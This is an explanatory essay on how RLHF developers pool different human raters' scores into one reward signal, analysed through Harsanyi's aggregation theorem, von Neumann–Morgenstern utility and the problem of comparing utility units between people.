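# Adding scores from different human raters: Harsanyi's theorem, comparable units and AI training

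## How many people's scores become one training signal

Companies that build AI language models pay raters, whom some papers call annotators or labelers, to judge the models' answers. They then train the models to write answers that people would judge well. Raters often disagree about the same answer, so the developer has to combine their judgements into one number, usually by adding or averaging. Economists and moral philosophers argued over this kind of addition long before language models existed, because they wanted to know whether one person's gain can make up for another's loss.

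Suppose two raters, Ruth and Karim, score the same two answers from 0 to 100. Ruth gives answer A 80 and answer B 40. Karim gives A 60 and B 75. The sums are 140 for A and 115 for B, so a developer who adds scores will train the model towards A. Adding the scores treats a point from Ruth as equal to a point from Karim. But Karim may rarely score far from the middle of the scale, in which case a 15-point gap is a strong preference for him. If one of his points is worth more than 2⅔ of hers, B comes out ahead.

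### From ratings to a reward model

The training method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. A developer collects prompts (questions and instructions), has one or more models answer them, and shows the answers to raters. The raters may choose the better of two answers, score each answer separately, or give a yes or no. *SoliReward* (2025), a paper on models that generate video, lists these formats and calls the choice between two answers the dominant one.

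People cannot judge everything a model writes during training. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes a pipeline in which the model writes 2,048 answers at every step. Developers therefore train a second model, the reward model, to predict how raters would judge an answer. A common design starts from an existing language model and adds a layer that turns the model's internal state at the end of an answer into a single number, the reward. The developer adjusts the reward model until its numbers fit the raters' judgements. Then the model being trained answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. No rater takes part in this last stage, so any quirk in how the developer combined the raters' judgements passes into the finished model unchecked.

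The choice of ratings can make a large difference to the trained model. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct separately with several reward models. The model's score on Arena Hard, a test of 500 difficult user requests, rose from 62.4 to 87.0 with a reward model trained on ratings of English answers, but only to 69.8 with one trained on ratings of answers in other languages. Both the prompts and the raters differed, so the gap does not measure the raters' influence alone.

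Developers now train many skills, especially mathematics and programming, on tasks where a computer can check the result. No such check exists for a story or a piece of advice, so developers still use human judgement. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 mentions paid workers who help improve its models through "preference selection". NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano* describes a reward model that reads two answers, reasons about their strengths and weaknesses, and gives each a helpfulness score from 1 to 5, along with a ranking score from 1 to 6 for the pair. Its training data include HelpSteer3, NVIDIA's collection of human ratings, and during training it loses reward for each point of difference between its scores and those in the data. When NVIDIA then trains the language model, each answer takes part in two comparisons. The average of its two helpfulness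 scores is its basic reward, apart from a tie-break and adjustments for length, so a point on the five-point scale becomes a point of reward. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) also uses a reward model that scores and ranks two answers, but takes only the overall scores as the training signal.

### Where the pooling happens

Some developers combine the raters' scores before any training. In *ReasonEdit* (2026), a paper on evaluating edited images, several raters scored written critiques from 1 to 5. The researchers converted each rater's scores into percentiles of that rater's own scores, averaged the percentiles for each critique, and trained a reward model on targets computed from the averages.

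For chat assistants, the HelpSteer3-Preference dataset is the best-documented recent case. It holds 40,476 comparisons, and more than 6,400 raters from 77 countries and regions worked on it. Three to five raters judged each pair of answers independently. If any rater declared that neither answer was valid, the researchers removed the pair. Otherwise, each rater chose one of six degrees of preference, which Wang and colleagues coded from −3 (Response 1 is much better) to 3 (Response 2 is much better), with no zero. For each pair, the researchers kept the three scores that agreed most and discarded the pair if those three differed by more than 2 points. They then averaged the three scores and rounded to the nearest whole number.

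Suppose five raters give 3, 2, 2, −1 and −3. The three closest scores are 3, 2 and 2. Their mean is 2⅓, which rounds to 2, so the recorded result is that Response 2 is better. That result doesn't show that two of the five raters preferred the other response. If three raters instead give 1, 1 and −1, the mean is ⅓, which rounds to 0. The researchers did not train their reward models on zeros, so this two-to-one majority is treated as a tie and left out. Averaging also treats the gaps between codes as differences in strength of preference. Because no option is coded 0, moving from "slightly better" for one response to "slightly better" for the other counts as two steps, twice as much as moving from "slightly better" to "better".

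Wang and colleagues report that the scores left after filtering agree closely, with a weighted kappa of 0.890, where 1 is perfect agreement. They credit this partly to the removal of outlying scores and contested pairs, so it doesn't show how much the 6,400 people agreed before filtering. The spread of scores also differed between groups of raters. One contractor's raters, who judged the general, science and programming answers, mostly gave scores near −2 and 2, while another contractor's raters, who judged the multilingual answers, mostly gave scores near the middle. The first contractor may have trained its raters to give stronger verdicts. The multilingual prompts may also have been easier, so that the answers differed less in quality, but nobody can separate the two explanations with these data.

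A developer who doesn't average the raters' scores can still combine them by fitting one reward model to everyone's data. The model's input is usually the prompt and the answer, with no information about who gave the rating, so it has to give each answer a single reward. Suppose Ruth's 80 and Karim's 60 for answer A both go into the training data unchanged, and the developer fits the model by least squares. The best reward *r* for A minimizes (*r* − 80)² + (*r* − 60)², which gives 70, the average. If the penalty is the distance instead of its square, any number from 60 to 80 fits equally well, and with more raters the best fit is the median. Choices between two answers are fitted with a different formula, usually the Bradley–Terry model, which also combines the raters' judgments into one reward for each answer.

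This hidden pooling is probably the more common sort. MultiPref, a dataset of 10,461 comparisons, has four judgements for each. *ResponseRank* (2025) trained reward models on one of the four, drawn at random for each comparison to imitate typical RLHF data, and kept the majority vote for testing. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) likewise describes a dataset in which most comparisons have a single rater. When each comparison has only one rater, different people's judgements are combined only during training, when the reward model has to find one set of rewards for all of them.

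### Estimates and preferences

Whether any of this is reasonable depends on why the raters disagree. Suppose Ruth and Karim are rating the accuracy of an answer about the boiling point of ethanol. Ruth's 80 and Karim's 60 are then imperfect readings of the same fact, and averaging them is ordinary good practice. If the raters' errors are independent and centred on zero, each with variance σ², the average of *n* raters has an error variance of σ²/*n*, so adding raters tends to bring the average closer to the truth. Dropping an outlier can also be sensible, since a reading far from all the others is more likely to be a mistake. The developer can also check whether Karim marks more harshly than Ruth by having both rate answers of known accuracy.

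Suppose instead that Ruth likes long answers and Karim likes short ones, and both have understood the answer perfectly. The average of 70 does not estimate anything that either of them perceived. A thousand more raters would give a more exact group average, but they would not reveal a correct length that Ruth or Karim had misjudged. The developer must decide how much each person's wishes should count, and discarding an outlying score would give that rater's wishes no weight.

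Most rating tasks mix estimates with preferences. Under the HelpSteer3 guidelines, raters give five-point ratings on several axes, one of which is correctness and completeness, and then an overall preference. Wang and colleagues say strong disagreement may mean that the task was "overly subjective" or that raters had missed something important. Removing ratings that missed an error improves the data, because those ratings are faulty estimates. But when raters disagree because they want different things, removing their ratings leaves out of the reward model's training data the cases where adding people's scores is hardest to justify.

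Treating it all as estimation has a fair defence, since a developer may not care what raters personally like. The guidelines set a standard, and raters report how well an answer meets it. Those who judged code for HelpSteer3, for example, had to check whether it contained enough comments and followed established style, whatever their own habits. On this view, raters disagree because some of them misapply the standard. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) object to applied work "conflating norm-specific judgments with all-things-considered preferences". The objection seems right for overall scores, because no guideline can settle in advance how much every missing comment weighs against every small bug, and raters use their own priorities to decide.

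Raters have the most room to differ on open-ended requests. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) collected choices from 25 people on each of 500 pairs of answers to such requests, and the raters often disagreed about which answer was better. Disagreement can come from random slips or from different tastes, but a model can learn to predict only the consistent differences between raters. For *TIGER* (2026), Gu, Lin and colleagues had two doctoral researchers rate the same 2,000 research ideas from −2 to 2, then trained a separate reward model on each person's ratings. On requests held back from training, the second researcher's own model put 80.0% of idea pairs in the same order as that researcher did, against 74.6% for the first researcher's model. When the models were tested on the first researcher's ratings, that researcher's own model scored 76.6% and the other scored 74.7%. This suggests that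 the two shared much of their judgement, but that at least the second differed consistently from the first. That difference could be a taste, or a consistent mistake about which ideas would work.

### Utility and its arbitrary unit

Combining preferences that really differ requires a number for how good each person considers an outcome to be. Economists call this number a utility. An ordinal utility gives only a ranking, so 3, 2, 1 and 100, 2, 1 are the same ordinal utility. A cardinal utility also gives the relative sizes of the differences, such as one gap being twice as large as another. Averaging requires cardinal utilities. In *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation*, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2022) point out that researchers who average ratings of generated text are treating them as cardinal utilities, usually without justification. They cite a survey in which 31 of 38 papers treated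 the steps of a rating scale as equal intervals, and one of them gave a reason.

The standard way to give meaning to the sizes of differences is to look at gambles, or lotteries, which yield different outcomes with stated probabilities. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1947 that if a person's preferences over gambles meet four consistency conditions, there is a utility, called the von Neumann–Morgenstern (VNM) utility, whose expected value ranks all gambles as the person does. First, the person can compare any two gambles. Second, the comparisons never run in a circle. Third, for any outcome between a better and a worse one, some gamble between those two is exactly as good. Fourth, mixing the same third prospect into two gambles does not change which one the person prefers.

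Suppose Ruth prefers a full answer to a short one and a short one to a wrong one. Suppose she is also equally happy with the short answer for certain and a gamble with a 70% chance of the full answer and a 30% chance of the wrong one. If we score the full answer 1 and the wrong one 0, the short answer must score 0.7, the expected value of the gamble. Other numbers would work just as well as 1 and 0.

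| | Utility *u* | 50*u* + 20 | *u*² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 1 | 70 | 1 |
| Short answer | 0.7 | 55 | 0.49 |
| Wrong answer | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| Expected value of the gamble | 0.7 | 55 | 0.7 |

Every number in the second column has changed, but the gamble still ties with the short answer. The same holds for any *au* + *b* with *a* above zero, because each gamble's expected value becomes *a* times the old one plus *b*, which leaves the ranking of gambles unchanged. Squaring keeps the ranking of the three answers but makes the gamble beat the short answer, which misrepresents Ruth's preferences. Her preferences fix the ratio between differences. The step from short to full is three sevenths of the step from wrong to short in both the first column (0.3 against 0.7) and the second (15 against 35).

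Training uses these differences because a model that produces each answer with some probability is a gamble, and RLHF pushes it towards a high expected reward. With the second column's numbers, a model that always writes the short answer has an expected reward of 55, and one that writes the full answer 80% of the time and the wrong one otherwise has an expected reward of 60. We cannot tell which model Ruth would prefer from a ranking of the three answers alone.

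The free choice of zero and unit does no harm for one person, but it causes a problem when we add two people's utilities. If we multiply Karim's utility by ten, it still describes every choice he would make, but it counts ten times as much in a sum with Ruth's. Nothing in either person's preferences shows which version is right. A common scale from 0 to 100 limits the numbers Karim can write down but doesn't fix how much he means by each. The same freedom is why Harsanyi's aggregation theorem, the best-known argument for adding utilities, leaves open how much weight each person should get.

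## Harsanyi's aggregation theorem and the weights it leaves open

In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, the economist John Harsanyi (1955) asked how a planner, someone who ranks policies on behalf of everyone, should rank them. In RLHF the planner is the developer, who has to decide which of two models serves people better. Harsanyi proved that if everyone's preferences and the planner's ranking meet a few conditions, the ranking must order policies by a weighted sum of people's utilities.

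### The premises

Harsanyi assumes that each person's preferences over gambles satisfy the four VNM conditions, and that the planner's do too. He also assumes that if every person is indifferent between two gambles, so is the planner. This premise is called Pareto indifference, after the economist Vilfredo Pareto.

Let *U*₁ to *U*ₙ be VNM utilities for the *n* people and *W* a VNM utility for the planner. Then

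*W* = *a*₁*U*₁ + *a*₂*U*₂ + … + *a*ₙ*U*ₙ + *c*

where the weights *a*₁ to *a*ₙ and the constant *c* are the same for every gamble. The constant never affects the ranking.

Pareto indifference is a stronger premise than it seems. As Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025) explain in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, premises of this kind make the planner's ranking depend only on individuals, which rules out what Harsanyi called "the separate interests of a superindividual state". For example, a developer who wants correct citations even where no user would notice or care violates the premise.

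### The proof

Suppose Ruth uses a model only for cooking and Karim uses it only for programming, so a developer can improve the answers for one without affecting the other. Ruth's utility, *R*, and Karim's utility, *K*, are each scaled to be 0 for the present model and 1 for the best model that person could have.

If two gambles have the same expected utility for Ruth and the same expected utility for Karim, both people are indifferent between them. The planner is therefore indifferent too, and *W* is the same for both gambles. So *W* depends only on *R* and *K*, and we can write *W* = *f*(*R*, *K*).

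If a fair coin decides which of two gambles to take, the expected utility of the toss is the average of the two gambles' expected utilities. This holds for *R* and *K*, and also for *W*, because the planner's preferences satisfy the VNM conditions too. So the value of *f* at the average of two pairs is the average of its values at those pairs. With a 30% chance of one gamble and a 70% chance of the other, both averages are weighted in those proportions.

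This tightly constrains *f*. We can set the planner's zero at the present model, so that *f*(0, 0) = 0, and compare two coin tosses, as Gustafsson and Kowalczyk do with pieces of fruit.

| | Heads | Tails | Ruth's expected utility | Karim's expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both gain or neither does | (*r*, *k*) | (0, 0) | *r*/2 | *k*/2 |
| Exactly one gains | (*r*, 0) | (0, *k*) | *r*/2 | *k*/2 |

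Ruth and Karim are each indifferent between the tosses, so the planner must be too. That gives ½*f*(*r*, *k*) + ½*f*(0, 0) = ½*f*(*r*, 0) + ½*f*(0, *k*), and therefore *f*(*r*, *k*) = *f*(*r*, 0) + *f*(0, *k*). The value of improving both people's answers is the value of improving Ruth's plus the value of improving Karim's.

We still need to find *f*(*r*, 0). Ruth is indifferent between an improvement worth *r* and a gamble that gives her best model with probability *r* and otherwise changes nothing. Karim is indifferent too, so the planner is as well, and *f*(*r*, 0) = *r* × *f*(1, 0). The same reasoning works for Karim. If we write *a* for *f*(1, 0) and *b* for *f*(0, 1), we have *W* = *aR* + *bK*. Choosing a different zero for the planner adds the constant, and each further person adds a term.

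Someone who dislikes inequality might prefer the toss in which both people gain or neither does, because it never leaves one person worse off than the other. Pareto indifference rules out that preference. Harsanyi accepted this consequence and thought that anyone who wanted more equality should give up the Pareto premise and keep the VNM conditions.

### Negative weights and weights that are not unique

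Pareto indifference alone allows negative weights. A planner with *W* = *R* − *K*, who wants Karim to do badly, satisfies it, because whenever Ruth and Karim are both indifferent between two gambles, *R* − *K* is the same for both gambles. Pivato, in *Weymark's Statement of Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem*, lists the stronger conditions that prevent this. If the planner must find one gamble at least as good as another whenever everyone does, the weights are zero or positive. Strong Pareto makes them all positive by adding that the planner must strictly prefer the first gamble if everyone finds it at least as good and at least one person strictly prefers it.

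The weights are unique, apart from multiplying them all by the same positive number, if for every person there are two gambles that only that person values differently. D'Aspremont and Mongin (2008), in *A Welfarist Version of Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, call this condition Independent Prospects. Ruth and Karim meet it, since one cares only about cooking answers and the other only about programming answers. Suppose Mei joins them, and she uses the model equally for both, so her utility *M* is the average of *R* and *K*. Then *R* + *K* + *M* equals 1.5*R* + 1.5*K* and also 2*R* + 2*K* − *M*. Planners using these three sets of weights will make the same choices in every case, although the first counts everyone equally, the second ignores Mei and the third counts her negatively. All three satisfy strong Pareto, so here it guarantees only that some set of positive weights fits their choices.

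Harsanyi's own proof had a gap here. According to Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, he assumed that any outcome for one person could be combined with any outcome for another, and stated this assumption only in 1992, after the philosopher Michael Resnik had pointed it out. Later proofs don't need the assumption, but without it the weights may not be unique. When many raters judge the same answers and have similar tastes, the weight given to one of them may not have a single value.

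### Equal weights need a unit

Each premise is about how one person or the planner ranks gambles, or about what the planner does when everyone is indifferent. None of them involves comparing Ruth's gain with Karim's. The weights therefore depend on the units we happened to choose for *R* and *K*. Suppose a developer who ranks by *R* + *K* must choose between the best cooking answers and somewhat better programming answers.

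| | *R* | *K* | 3*K* | *R* + *K* | *R* + ⅓(3*K*) | *R* + 3*K* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best cooking answers | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Better programming answers | 0 | 0.6 | 1.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.8 |

Karim's preferences fit 3*K* as well as *K*. If we switch to 3*K* and cut his weight from 1 to ⅓, the developer still chooses the cooking answers, but if we leave his weight at 1, the developer chooses the programming answers. So weights of 1 and ⅓ for Karim can describe the same developer, and two developers who give everyone a weight of 1 can choose different answers.

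Gustafsson and Kowalczyk point out that we can always build a positive weight into a person's unit, so any planner who satisfies Harsanyi's premises and strong Pareto is maximizing an unweighted sum of some set of utilities. Even a developer who cares a hundred times more about Ruth than about Karim could truthfully claim to be doing this, so the absence of weights in a formula is no evidence that it treats people equally.

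*Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey, 2024) gives an example with two equally large groups choosing between options *a* and *b*. Everyone's utility for *b* is 0. In the first group, 90% have a utility of 1 for *a* and the rest have −1. In the second, 30% have 1 and the rest have −1. The groups' average utilities for *a* are 0.8 and −0.4, which add up to 0.4, so *a* wins. If we triple every utility in the second group, its average becomes −1.2, the sum becomes −0.4, and *b* wins. We couldn't determine which set of numbers to use from data on people's choices, however much we had.

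Requiring the planner to treat people symmetrically doesn't settle the weights. D'Aspremont and Mongin express this requirement as a condition called Anonymity, under which swapping two people's utility numbers makes no difference to the planner. If we apply it to *R* and *K*, the best cooking answers for Ruth are exactly as good as the best programming answers for Karim. If we apply it to *R* and 3*K*, the best cooking answers for Ruth are only as good as a third of Karim's gain from the best programming answers. Both rules are symmetrical in form, but they contradict each other. Anonymity leads to equal weights only when the numbers already measure everyone's utility in the same unit.

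A developer also cannot find fixed weights that work for every choice of unit. If Ruth and Karim both have positive weights, we can make the programming answers win by making Karim's unit small enough, which makes his numbers large, and we can make them lose by making his unit large enough. Only a rule that gives one person all the weight avoids this. The developer could instead adjust the weights to the utilities, for example by dividing each person's utility by the gap between the utilities of their best and worst outcomes, but that is itself a choice of unit. The economist Amartya Sen objected that Harsanyi's weights may depend in this way on the utilities being added. Mongin (1994), in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, agrees that a derivation of utilitarianism has to avoid this dependence, because utilitarians traditionally give everyone the same weight in advance. He adds that stating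 the necessary symmetry condition requires considering more than one set of utility functions.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk get equal weights by starting from well-being, how good a person's life is, and assuming that we can compare levels of it between people. Their Principle of Impartiality holds that two outcomes are equally good if they differ only in who has which level of well-being. So if Ruth is at level *v* and Karim is at level *w*, swapping their levels gives an equally good outcome. If *R* and *K* already have Harsanyi's weights built in, then *R*(*v*) + *K*(*w*) = *R*(*w*) + *K*(*v*), which rearranges to *R*(*v*) − *R*(*w*) = *K*(*v*) − *K*(*w*). A move from one level to another therefore counts the same whoever makes it. But this argument requires us to know when Ruth and Karim are at the same level, which we can't learn from their preferences over gambles. Harsanyi himself reached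 equal weights by a separate argument, in which he imagined a chooser with an equal chance of being anyone. The forum post *Harsanyi's simple "proof" of utilitarianism* quotes that argument from his 1955 paper.

Philosophers have disagreed about whether the theorem involves comparisons between people. John Broome held that it presupposes them. Richard Jeffrey held that we can derive them from it if we have already accepted some social ranking as fair. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk side with Jacob Nebel, who holds that the theorem neither presupposes nor implies them, and the table above supports him. Jeffrey's point is still useful for examining an existing system. If a developer treats Ruth's move from 0 to 1 as exactly as good as Karim's move from 0 to 0.5, we can work out that the developer counts one unit of *K* as two of *R*, though not whether that weighting is right.

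### Fair chances

The best-known objection to the premises comes from the economist Peter Diamond, who in 1967 rejected the VNM conditions for the planner. *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions* (Epstein and Segal, 1992) retells his example. A government has one indivisible good and two identical people, A and B. It can give the good to A or toss a coin for it. If the government is indifferent between A having the good and B having it, the fourth VNM condition requires it to be indifferent between the toss and giving the good to A. The sum of expected utilities is also the same, since 1 + 0 and ½ + ½ both equal 1. But many people would say the toss is better because it gives B a fair chance.

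The example applies to language models too. Suppose Ruth and Karim ask the same question and want different styles of answer. A model that alternates between the styles can never have a higher expected sum of scores than one that always uses the style with the higher sum. A commenter on the forum post *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* gives an example with six people and one slice of pie. If one of them likes pie slightly more than the others do, rolling a die to decide who gets the slice produces a strictly lower expected sum than giving it to that person.

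Harsanyi replied in 1975. According to Epstein and Segal, he argued that if deliberate randomization had moral value, we would have to accept highly counterintuitive policies. One difficulty is that the government might never stop tossing the coin. If A wins the first toss, the government again faces a choice between giving A the good and tossing a coin, and if it prefers tossing, it should toss again. Diamond's supporters can answer that the situation has changed, because B has now had a fair chance. But if a past toss matters to B, a defender of the theorem can count "losing a fair draw" and "losing without a draw" as different outcomes. If B minds the second more, B's utility will be lower in that outcome, and the sum will be higher with the toss. This seems to me the better reply, though it works only if the people concerned care about the procedure.

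Epstein and Segal agree with Diamond and prove a rival theorem. They drop the fourth condition for the planner and require instead that, when two gambles are equally good overall but people disagree about which is better, a fair toss between them is strictly better than either. They also require that, when two gambles are equally good overall, a one-third chance of the first and a two-thirds chance of the second is as good as the reverse, and likewise for other probabilities. Together with strong Pareto and a continuity condition, these requirements imply that the planner ranks gambles by a quadratic formula, which can include products of people's utilities, as in *R* + *K* + *RK*. This formula gives 1 when one person is certain to get the good, and 1.25 when a fair toss decides who gets it, because each person's expected utility is then ½.

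A developer who adopted this formula would still need a common unit. Tripling *K* changes the ranking, as before, and moving Karim's zero now changes it too, because the formula multiplies *K* by *R*. The general quadratic formula for two people has five coefficients, compared with two weights in Harsanyi's. Diamond's objection is a reason to doubt that scores should be added, but it doesn't help compare one person's gain with another's.

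### Different probabilities

The theorem also needs everyone to agree on the probabilities. Suppose Ruth and Karim are considering a bet on a yes-or-no question. If the answer is yes, Ruth gains 1 unit of utility and Karim loses 1.2; if it is no, Karim gains 1 and Ruth loses 1.2. Ruth thinks the chance of yes is 80%, and Karim thinks it is 20%. Each expects to gain 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 1.2 = 0.56, so both want the bet. But the sum of their utilities falls by 0.2 whichever answer is correct. A planner who adds their utilities with equal weights will therefore reject a bet that both of them want, whatever probability the planner uses.

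Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, notes this limit and credits Desai and colleagues with showing that the theorem fails when people use their own probabilities. He suggests applying the theorem to the preferences people would have if they all used the same probabilities, such as those of the system that combines their preferences. This removes the conflict in the wager, because Ruth gains on average only if the chance of yes is above 54.5% and Karim only if it is below 45.5%, so no shared probability makes both want the wager. Their agreement depended on at least one of them being badly wrong about the odds, and a planner has little reason to respect such an agreement.

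The repair is harder with ratings. Suppose an answer tells someone with a headache to see a doctor, and Ruth gives it a low score. She may think the headache is almost certainly harmless, or she may agree about the risk but mind the wasted afternoon more than other people do. A developer who wants to replace her probabilities with better ones can't separate them from her values using a single overall score.

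### The theorem in writing about AI

*Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, which other forum writers were citing by January 2013, is an early attempt to apply the theorem to AI. CEV (coherent extrapolated volition) is Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal that a very powerful AI should do what humanity would want if people knew more and had thought for longer. The post argues that such an AI would have to add people's utilities. Instead of Pareto indifference, it assumes that the AI prefers one option to another whenever everyone does, and that there is at least one pair of options for which everyone prefers the same one.

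Pareto indifference then follows. Suppose everyone is indifferent between A and B, but the AI strictly prefers B. If we mix a tiny chance of C into A and the same chance of D into B, everyone prefers the first mixture, so the AI must too, however tiny the chance. But by the third VNM condition, a strict preference for B would survive a small enough change, so the AI cannot strictly prefer B.

The argument supports adding, but the post leaves the weights open. Its author proposes to "agree on some way to normalize each individual's utility function", and concedes in the comments that no objective, unbiased way exists. Readers worried about utility monsters, imagined beings who get far more utility from resources than anyone else and so would receive nearly everything. The author answered that we could multiply such a being's utility by a small number. That is correct, but it lets whoever chooses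 the normalization decide how much anyone receives. In this proposal, equal weights would come from a negotiation.

Harsanyi's premises do rule out weights that change with the subject. A commenter on the post imagines that Alice values a cure for prostate cancer at 10 and one for breast cancer at 15, while Bob values them at 100 and 150. We might count Alice double on breast cancer and Bob double on prostate cancer, because those diseases mostly affect people of their sex. The breast cancer cure then totals 180 and the prostate cancer cure 210, so we choose the prostate cancer cure even though Alice and Bob both prefer the other one.

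Developers can make the same mistake when they assign raters by subject. Suppose Ruth rates only cooking answers and Karim only programming answers, but this time each uses the model equally for both. A change to the cooking answers makes Ruth better off by 1 and Karim worse off by 2, and a change to the programming answers makes Karim better off by 1 and Ruth worse off by 2. Both changes get higher ratings, because only the person who gains from each one rates it. After training, each has gained 1 on one subject and lost 2 on the other, so both are worse off by their own standards, whatever units we use. If they disagreed only about facts, it would make sense to rely on whoever knew the subject better. When they want different things, the developer can avoid the problem by having both, or one chosen at random, rate each subject.

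Pitis uses the theorem for AI systems that serve several people or pursue several goals. He deliberately keeps the weak premise, Pareto indifference, so that a system can give a negative weight to a sociopath's preferences. The weights in his version can be any numbers except zero. His main result is a further obstacle to adding when people discount the future at different rates. In his example, a day's play is worth 0.5 and each later day's play counts half as much as the day before, while a day's work is worth 0.3 and loses only a tenth of its value per day. Adding the two gives 3.00 for working every day, 3.20 for playing today and working from tomorrow, and 1.00 for playing every day. An agent that follows the sum plays today and plans to start work tomorrow. Tomorrow it faces the same choice, so it ends up playing every day, the worst of the three. The example assumes the values 0.5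 and 0.3, which already fix how much play is worth in terms of work.

*The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025), a more recent paper on RLHF, proposes a way to estimate a population's average utility from choices between pairs of answers. It cites Harsanyi's theorem to justify using an unweighted average. Its summary of the theorem's premises includes the requirement that social preferences "treat users symmetrically", and the equal weights come from this requirement. Like Anonymity, the requirement has no definite meaning until everyone's utility has the same unit.

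Aouad and colleagues' statistical model puts people's utilities on a common scale by assuming that everyone's choices contain the same amount of random noise. Anyone who finds one answer better by 1 unit then chooses it about 73% of the time. If Ruth chooses more consistently than Karim, the model treats her preferences as stronger. Aouad and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that their utilities describe definite outcomes, not gambles, whereas Harsanyi's proof depends on gambles at every step. The equal weights in their average therefore rest on the assumption of equal noise, which his theorem does not support.

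## Units, zero points and when scores can be added

Under Harsanyi's theorem, a developer should add utilities, but changing one person's unit can change which option has the highest total, as it did with Ruth's cooking answers and Karim's programming answers. To see whether changing a zero point can do the same, suppose Ana and Ben each have a VNM utility for two answers, A and B.

| | Ana | Ben | Sum | Sum after tripling Ana's utilities | Sum after adding 100 to Ana's utilities |
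|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 10 | 40 | 50 | 70 | 150 |
| Answer B | 0 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 160 |

If Ana scores option A at 10 and option B at 0, and Ben scores A at 40 and B at 60, B wins by 60 to 50. Tripling Ana's scores doesn't change her preferences, but it makes A win by 70 to 60. Any multiple above 2 also makes A win, because Ana's lead for A then exceeds Ben's 20-point lead for B. Adding 100 to Ana's original scores raises both totals equally, so B still wins by 10. When the same people score every option, the ranking by total score therefore depends on their units but not on their zero points.

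But tripled numbers could mean either that Ana has come to care three times as much, in which case A should perhaps win, or that she feels exactly as before and we have only switched to a smaller unit. Nebel's framework replaces utility numbers with the properties they are supposed to represent, to distinguish a real change in well-being from a change of unit. Most of the literature instead follows Amartya Sen, who kept the numbers and asked which changes to them a planner must ignore.

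### Three assumptions about comparability

In Sen's approach, the planner needs a rule that turns any list of utility functions, one per person, into a ranking of the options. An assumption about comparability specifies which changes to the utility numbers leave their information the same, and the rule must return the same ranking after any such change. *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice* (d'Aspremont and Gevers, 1977) defines the main assumptions this way. Here *u*ᵢ is person *i*'s utility, and every β is above zero.

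| Assumption | Allowed change | Comparisons that survive it |
|---|---|---|
| No comparability | αᵢ + βᵢ*u*ᵢ: each person's zero and unit can change separately | One of Ana's gains against another of Ana's gains |
| Unit comparability | αᵢ + β*u*ᵢ: zeros can change separately, but everyone's unit changes together | Also Ana's gain against Ben's loss |
| Full comparability | α + β*u*ᵢ: everyone's zero and unit change together | Also whether Ana is better off than Ben |

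The more ways we allow people's numbers to be changed, the less information the planner can use. When we move from answer A to answer B, Ben gains 20 and Ana loses 10. If we triple both people's numbers, he gains 60 and she loses 30, so the ratio is still two to one. Tripling only her numbers changes the ratio, so the ratio is meaningless under no comparability, which allows that change. With answer A, Ana is at 10 and Ben is at 40. Ben is still higher if we add 100 to both people's numbers, but not if we add it only to Ana's.

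A natural compromise would be to give everyone a common zero while leaving the units separate. D'Aspremont and Gevers prove that this is no better than no comparability if the common zero can itself move. We can see why by shifting Ana's numbers alone, using only changes that the compromise allows:

| | Ana: A, B | Ben: A, B |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 10, 0 | 40, 60 |
| Halve Ana's numbers | 5, 0 | 40, 60 |
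| Add 10 to everyone's | 15, 10 | 50, 70 |
| Double Ana's | 30, 20 | 50, 70 |
| Subtract 10 from everyone's | 20, 10 | 40, 60 |

Ana's numbers have risen by 10 and Ben's have not changed, so the planner has learned nothing from the common zero. A zero with a fixed meaning, such as an answer exactly as good as no answer, would be more useful. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* describes a rule that relies on such a zero and counts how many people fall below it. But even with a fixed zero, we still wouldn't know how to weigh Ana's 10 points against Ben's 20.

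### Why cardinal utilities are not enough

Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no rule for combining people's rankings can meet a short list of conditions. Restated for utilities, with a finite number of people and at least three options, the conditions are:

- The rule works for every possible list of utility functions.
- It returns a complete ranking with no cycles.
- If everyone strictly prefers one option to another, the ranking does too. This is the weak Pareto principle.
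- The ranking of two options depends only on people's utilities for those two. This is independence of irrelevant alternatives.
- No one person is a dictator, whose strict preferences always prevail.

Arrow allowed the planner to use only rankings. Sen proved in 1970 that Arrow's conditions still contradict one another when the planner has cardinal utilities but cannot compare them between people (no comparability). He summarized the result as "cardinality alone seems to kill no dragons" (quoted in Baccelli 2022, *Interpersonal Comparisons of What?*).

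Independence lets the planner use only two numbers from each person when ranking A and B. If each person's zero and unit are free, we can turn any two numbers into any other two in the same order. Ben's 40 and 60 become 1 and 2 if we divide by 20 and subtract 1. They become 0 and 1,000 if we subtract 40 and multiply by 50. We therefore learn only that Ben prefers B, which we already knew from his ranking. Blackorby and Bossert (2004), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, give the general formula for such a change and use it to show that cardinal utilities without comparability add no usable information to ordinal ones here. Roberts (2006), in *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach*, explains the same point through differences. To compare two of Ben's gains, we need his utilities for at least three options, and independence excludes the third.

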